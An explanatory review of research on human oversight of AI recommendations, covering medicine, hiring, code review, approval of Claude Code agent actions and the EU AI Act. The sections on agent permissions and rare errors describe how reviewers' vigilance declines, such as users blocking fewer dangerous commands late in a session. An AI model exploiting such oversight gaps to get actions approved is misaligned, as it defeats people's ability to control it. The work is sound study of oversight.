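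Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In a more recent result, GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the puzzle game averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy of 53% across all the recorded moves. But its confidence was a weak guide to whether an individual move was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong move, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the harder puzzles that participants judged, it did no better than guessing.

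Developers can train models to hedge more accurately. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that extra training made the hedges of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, match its accuracy more closely and better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But people differ widely in how much doubt they infer from the same phrase. If a chatbot writes that a restaurant is "probably" open, one diner may set off at once and another may phone first.

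## Whether people who check automated recommendations catch the errors

In human oversight, a person reviews automated recommendations and can reject them. For example, an airport officer opens a suitcase that a machine has marked, or a radiographer reads a scan that a program has already classified, partly to catch the machine's mistakes. This arrangement assumes that the reviewer notices wrong recommendations, is willing to reject them, and seldom rejects right ones. The last condition matters because a good machine is usually right, so the reviewer has far more chances to reject a right recommendation than to correct a wrong one.

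### A thousand recommendations

In an invented example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones and so corrects 20. If she also rejects 20 of the 950 right ones (2.1%), she adds 20 errors, and the total is still 50.

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *h* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, she breaks even when the share of right recommendations she rejects is

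*f* = *h* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If 5% of the program's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, *f* is 2.1%. If the program improves until only 1% are wrong, and she still catches 40% of them, *f* falls to 0.4%. As the program gets more accurate, she can reject fewer right recommendations without making the results worse. With two options, she improves the results only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong.

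This reviewer is fairly good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. She accepts 97.9% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8. With the same ability, she could do some good by rejecting fewer recommendations. If she rejected only 0.5% of the right ones, she would catch about 21% of the wrong ones, correcting about 11 errors and introducing about 5.

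If 20 missed tumours become 20 needless follow-up scans, the number of errors is unchanged but the patients are much better off.

### Teams and their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples). Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

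Most of those machines were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI alone. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second difference would put the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

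AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. But the same pattern appeared with different machines and papers, which makes it more credible.

Both analyses include people and machines that worked together in ways other than oversight, so their results are not specific to it. Comparing a team with the better of the person or the machine working alone is also a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better. The results are no more encouraging in medicine, where review of a machine's advice is common. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

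### Noticing a wrong recommendation

Some of the clearest evidence that experts can miss a machine's errors comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

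| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong | Right overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The last column is a rough estimate of accuracy on the 40 later mammograms. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of them, and only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than that.

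These figures compare radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with right and wrong suggestions. They don't show how often the radiologists would have been right with no suggestion, so some of the errors may not have come from the advice. Some may also have been harmless, such as confusing categories 1 and 2, because neither suggests cancer.

Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 cases, once with AI and once without. In half of the cases, the AI marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. With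 30 readings at each level of experience, the study could have missed a small effect on very experienced readers, but their contrast with the inexperienced readers is large.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

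Three physicians independently scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

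Those averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the misled group did as well on those cases as the other group did, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That would mean the wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot, but most diagnoses were still right, perhaps partly because participants didn't have to look at the recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

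The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap comes from good recommendations helping the other physicians. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another medical study that did include a baseline without advice, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI support than with none. According to the same review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

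### Rejecting right recommendations

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists at every experience level chose a different category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right, which is why most of them had an accuracy below 70%.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial of OpenAI's GPT-4, concluded that access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone did better than they did. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 attending physicians and residents worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

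The physicians had to question the model themselves, and some may have asked too little or described the case badly. They would then never have seen the answer the model gave when working alone, so what looks like under-reliance may not mean that they rejected its advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test of how reviewers respond to advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) began with data collected from 528 Italians and Germans, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back.

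The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay the most. A "generic" version of each program used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring them or lending to them. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done. About a third received no advice, and the rest saw grades from either the fair or the generic program.

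The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants that the professionals chose with those that the program recommended.

| Task and program | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no program | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, generic | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 | 114.9 |
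| Hiring, no program | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and advice did not reliably improve their choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the study, said they had largely ignored the AI's advice.

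The programs' advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants. The researchers acknowledge that the programs may look better than they are because the data set was small and no part of it was kept aside for a final test. The professionals' experience was also of limited use, since few people in human resources have learned to use age and income to estimate how fast someone can add.

### Overseeing a program that discriminates

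Gaudeul and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether oversight would stop a discriminatory program from leading to discriminatory choices. They told the professionals who had the generic program that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These professionals therefore did not have to detect the problem themselves, and the experiment mostly tested whether they were willing to reject such advice.

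The professionals followed the generic programs as much as the fair ones. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The generic programs favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, and people who used them made choices biased against women and Italians. With the fair programs, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

People can ignore most of the advice and still take on its bias, because a program that favours men pushes in the same direction every time a man and a woman are compared, while the professionals' own reasons for disagreeing varied. Over thousands of choices, even a weak bias can show up clearly. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and the low adherence supports that description, but a woman who lost a job to a less able man would be harmed either way.

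The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic program, since its recommendations would have earned them more than the fair program's. In interviews with 13 of them afterwards, they saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers with those priorities offer little protection against discrimination that their employer tolerates or profits from.

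They also believed they could judge individual cases and softer qualities better than AI. The experiment couldn't test this, because they saw only the six characteristics that the generic program used. In a real interview, a recruiter might learn that an applicant with a modest record had been caring for a sick parent, which wouldn't be in the program's data.

### Errors that a reviewer can look up

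Reviewers did much better when they could compare a recommendation with the evidence. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 American online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The workers could see each table and the rules for which figures counted. The researchers had written the suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. They scored each person on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

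People handled 66–68% of the suggestions correctly, whereas accepting every one would have been right 43% of the time. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently miscopied a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules about which figures counted.

The same lack of understanding led people to reject correct advice. To see that one suggestion, from a BlackBerry report, was correct, people had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% handled it correctly. In both kinds of case, having the rules in front of them was not enough when they didn't know how to apply them.

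Attitudes to AI predicted how well people did. Some participants had answered questions about AI at least a week before the task, so what they did in it can't have influenced their answers. Those who were more sceptical accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right ones. This is only limited support for hiring sceptics, because four in seven suggestions were wrong, which made suspicion useful. The same suspicion could make results worse with a machine that is nearly always right.

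Offering half of the participants a 75 pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either. Participants had to work out for themselves that those early suggestions were wrong, so this result fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people adjust to an adviser's record mainly when they learn the correct answers.

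Beck and colleagues also had half the participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work led people to reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, so it would have looked harmful if only missed errors were counted. Accuracy was slightly higher in this group (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

### When errors are rare

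The experiments with planted errors all used machines that were wrong far more often than people would accept in practice. The table applies the formula from the invented example to the machines' error rates, assuming a reviewer catches 40% of wrong recommendations.

| Recommendations reviewed | Share that were wrong | Share of right ones she can reject before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 2% |
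| Mammograms | 30% | 17% |
| Brain scans, and physicians' cases with planted errors | 50% | 40% |
| Emissions figures | 57% | 53% |

A reviewer can reject half of the right emissions figures and still make fewer errors than the machine, so the participants' success in that task is weak evidence of how they would do with a more accurate machine. If the four scored errors included one of each type, people caught about two-thirds of them and, judging by their overall accuracy, rejected roughly one in ten right suggestions, not counting the BlackBerry figure. Someone who reviewed the invented program's 1,000 recommendations in the same way would correct about 33 wrong ones but replace about 95 right ones with errors, more than doubling the number of errors.

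People would probably review a machine differently if they knew it was usually right. They might reject fewer of its correct recommendations, but they might also check less carefully and miss more of the wrong ones, as pilots have done with reliable instruments. Experiments with many machine errors could therefore overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work.

The mix of cases can also differ from real work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond when cancer is common and when they have AI support. Half of the women whose mammograms they used had cancer, but very few do in ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects half the women to have cancer may find a program's warning more believable than she would at work.

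Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In a 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers did little better than chance at telling notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, which counts against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they caught its errors.

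### What good reviewers know

Reviewers can improve on a machine when they have relevant knowledge that it lacks. The supply-chain experts who improved algorithmic forecasts presumably had such knowledge. The people in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment who could see the board also had it, and they rejected more of the AI's wrong moves. The very experienced readers of brain scans could recognise a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm, even though they had no extra images.

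*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of job candidates from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Some were recommended by the portal's AI, some were compiled by recruiters searching manually, and some came from recruiters who checked the AI's recommendations and then searched for more people. NERDS, the Copenhagen research group that announced the study, reports that the recruiters' own lists were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and that the combined lists were the fairest.

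These recruiters could add candidates as well as approve or reject the ones they were given, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to pick one of two applicants. If the recommended list contained mostly men, a recruiter could look for qualified women whom the AI had left out.

Recruiters chose whether to check the recommendations, so those who did may have been more careful, or may have been filling jobs for which a balanced list was easier to find. The comparison measured the gender balance of the candidates that recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, and a fairer list does not necessarily lead to better hires.

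Vaccaro and colleagues found a related pattern across many experiments with generative AI. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two was better alone. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people contribute most where they have knowledge beyond the machine's and least where they repeat a judgement the machine makes better.

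Oversight may also be worth having when people would otherwise refuse to use a good program. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which involving a person made automated decisions less accurate but increased their uptake. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters were likewise far more willing to use a model they could adjust. A reviewer who makes some of the program's recommendations worse may still leave people better off than if they relied on their own judgement.

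## How checking can be arranged, and what the law asks of it

A reviewer who approves whatever a machine recommends slows decisions down without protecting anyone from the machine's mistakes. Organisations can try to make her review more effective by changing when she sees the recommendation, who else checks it, which cases she reviews and what she is held accountable for.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

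A radiographer could classify each scan herself before she sees the program's answer, then look again at any scan where the two differ. The program then can't influence her first answer, but it also saves her no work, because she still classifies every scan.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some saw its suggestion at once. Others, depending on their group, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before they follow the advice.

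| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing made no detectable difference. The averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions when they saw them immediately and about 67% with forcing, so forcing probably made them a little warier of good advice too.

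The experiment found no evidence that answering first worked better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks the design its staff prefer may pick the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

Later experiments suggest that already having an answer protects people only weakly against bad advice. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the advice, yet most people in several groups dropped their answer for that of a machine that was guessing or had always been wrong. Neither team had a comparison group that saw the advice first, and such a group might have done even worse.

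### A second reader

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, provided the two work separately. In the invented example of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, suppose the two reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently. The result then depends on whether either reviewer can reject a recommendation alone.

| Rule | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Errors left |
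|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Either of two reviewers can reject | 32 | about 40 | 58 |
| Both must reject | 8 | fewer than 1 | 42 |

If either reviewer can reject a recommendation, they catch the most wrong ones but leave the most errors overall, because they also reject twice as many right ones. This rule can still be better when acting on a wrong recommendation is much worse than failing to act on a right one, as when police use face recognition to decide whom to arrest. Requiring both to reject takes less work, because the second reviewer only needs to see the 40 recommendations that the first rejected.

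Two real reviewers would gain less than this. They will find many of the same cases hard, and if both can see the machine's answer, it may mislead them in the same way. Each may also check less carefully because she expects the other to catch any mistakes.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People miss more errors when errors are rare, and inattention is only part of the reason. A reviewer is seldom certain that a recommendation is wrong, so she has to weigh her doubt against how often the machine errs. A slight doubt is reason enough to reject a recommendation from a machine that is wrong half the time, but if the machine is wrong once in a hundred cases, the doubt is more likely to be her own mistake.

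Signal detection theory gives the size of this effect. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, a reviewer makes the fewest errors overall when her bias is

*c* = −ln[(1 − *e*) / *e*] / *d*′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rarer the errors, the more readily she should accept. The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.8, about the same ability as the reviewer in the invented example.

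| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share of them she catches | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 408 | 92 |
| 50 | 23% | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If ten in every thousand recommendations are wrong, the best she can do is accept almost everything and catch one error in about 2,000 recommendations. She could be fully attentive and still seem to be approving recommendations without checking them.

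An organisation can help a checker catch more errors by giving her better evidence, such as the table from which the machine copied a figure. This raises her *d*′, a measure of how well she tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. If the organisation tells her that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, she will also catch more errors, but she will reject more correct recommendations.

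### Planted errors and accountability

In airport baggage screening, software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag and afterwards tell the officer whether she caught it. A hospital could do the same by adding wrong recommendations to scans whose diagnosis it already knows, as long as it withdraws the recommendations before anyone acts on them.

Planted errors show how many errors a reviewer misses, which ordinary records can't. They also give her the feedback people need to adjust to a machine's track record. But if she catches about 40% of errors, an employer would need to plant roughly 90 to estimate her rate to within ten percentage points, and she has to spend time on each.

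Planting errors also makes them less rare. A reviewer who comes to expect 50 errors per thousand recommendations, when only 10 are real, would by the formula catch 23% of the real ones, up from 5% without planting. She would find about two real errors and reject five or six correct recommendations. That is a good trade at an airport, where a rejection means opening a suitcase, but a poor one where refusing correct advice does as much harm as following wrong advice.

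An employer can also hold reviewers accountable for their decisions, which reduced automation bias in aviation research. The effect should depend on what reviewers are held accountable for. A reviewer who is blamed only for the errors she lets through has a reason to reject too much. Having to justify every disagreement with the machine gives her a reason to approve too much. Even having to type in a corrected figure made people in Beck and colleagues' experiment reject fewer suggestions.

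Holding people accountable for accuracy covers both kinds of mistake, so somebody has to find out later which recommendations were right. A hospital can often do this when a patient returns, but a company that turns down an applicant seldom learns how well she would have done the job.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A program can also handle the clear cases itself and pass only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. Suppose it marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The same reviewer now sees recommendations that are wrong 30% of the time. By the formula, she would catch about 20 of the 30 wrong ones and reject 6 right ones, for a net reduction of 14 errors after 100 reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 would reduce errors by only about 6.

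Nobody checks the other 20 errors, because the program was confident about them. This matters for language models, which state many of their wrong answers without hedging. The doubtful cases may also be hard for the reviewer, and if her *d*′ is lower on them, much of the gain disappears.

### Workload and loss of practice

A reviewer who sees only the hardest cases also gets little practice at ordinary ones. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator no longer practises the job every day, but still has to step in at rare and crucial moments. The rest of the time she has to monitor the machine, which is exhausting. Bainbridge argued that such operators need more training than they did before automation.

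The argument also applies to programs that read scans. Very experienced readers resisted the AI's false marks in the brain-scan study, and they presumably gained much of their experience by reading scans unaided. Newcomers who always work with a program may never gain that experience.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how a heavy mental load affects trust. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people built a pyramid of ten blocks with a robot arm. Before each of the robot's moves, participants could let it continue or take over, but taking over meant losing the reward for that move. In the harder versions, they had to work from camera images. They trusted the robot more when the load was high.

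The earlier studies the paper reviews mostly found that a heavier workload lowered people's trust in a robot they supervised. When a robot assisted them, busy people tended to rely on it more, in some studies even while doubting its advice. An overloaded reviewer may therefore trust a machine less and still approve more of its recommendations.

Short deadlines did not make Shaw and Nave's participants follow more wrong answers, but a timed puzzle is not much like a backlog that grows every week.

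### Reviewing twice as much code

The best field evidence on such a queue comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They used records of 196,212 pull requests to study 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted changes per engineer within a year.

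By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

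The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and the extra work went mostly into approvals without comment. But after the goal was set, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, after allowing for their size.

The number of visible mistakes did not rise sharply. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may already have been catching few serious errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. Problems may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. Their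 evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI. Also, a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks in steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask the user to approve each one. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, so that for many users a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) does most of this checking. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests.

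A high approval rate does not by itself show blind trust. Anthropic thinks most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. A user who catches all ten and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99%. Another user who misses all ten but refuses 30 harmless commands, because she wants the work done differently, has a lower rate of 97% despite being less careful.

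Testing with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a site for software developers, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

This is stronger evidence that people stop checking, because the commands were dangerous throughout and people still blocked a falling share of them. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product and used it to justify the new default. We also can't tell which reviewer is better from catch rates without knowing the share of safe commands each one blocks, though Anthropic says the automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

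Users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for single commands. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve smaller requests by reflex. The comparison does not prove this, because plans also give people more to disagree with. Still, it suggests that an agent might get more useful supervision by asking fewer, larger questions.

Experienced users more often approve an agent's actions in advance. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study of agent use, published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the figure was above 40% for users with about 750 sessions, and the rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

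These users may be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which is compatible with calibrated trust. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that the default setting at the time required approval for every action, so part of the rise may come from users changing that setting to suit themselves.

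### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
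- remain aware that they may over-rely on its output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice misled even physicians with 20 hours of training on language models.

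A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by her face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to the Act's introductory text as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these fields.

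These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a hospital's diagnostic program. A robot that recommends restaurants would probably not count as high-risk.

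The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in November, still gives both dates and notes that they will not move automatically if the standards are late.

Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a former negotiator of the Act who warns that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. It also quotes critics who fear that companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline.

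### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Requiring oversight may do harm if it persuades governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021; journal version 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and shift blame from the officials and companies behind a system to the staff who use it.

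Some of Green's evidence comes from courts and policing. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites a study of a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

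In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this contradictory, because a program can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway.

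Green also objects to guidance that treats a decision as fully automated when the human reviewer agrees with the machine too often. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. When the algorithm is good, a reviewer who has to show some disagreement may reject correct recommendations to prove she is checking.

Green would not leave decisions to algorithms alone. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

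Defenders of oversight rules reply that the rules were never meant to work alone. Governance specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that oversight cannot address every problem and depends on the overseer's training and authority. Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Defenders can also argue that a person with the power to stop a system gives those it affects someone to appeal to, though this helps little if that person has no real influence over how the system works.

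Another reply is that regulators could test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have taken a course, but that would not answer Green's objection. An experiment with planted errors could show how many wrong recommendations the staff catch and how many right ones they reject. Green wants agencies to produce similar evidence before they adopt an algorithm.
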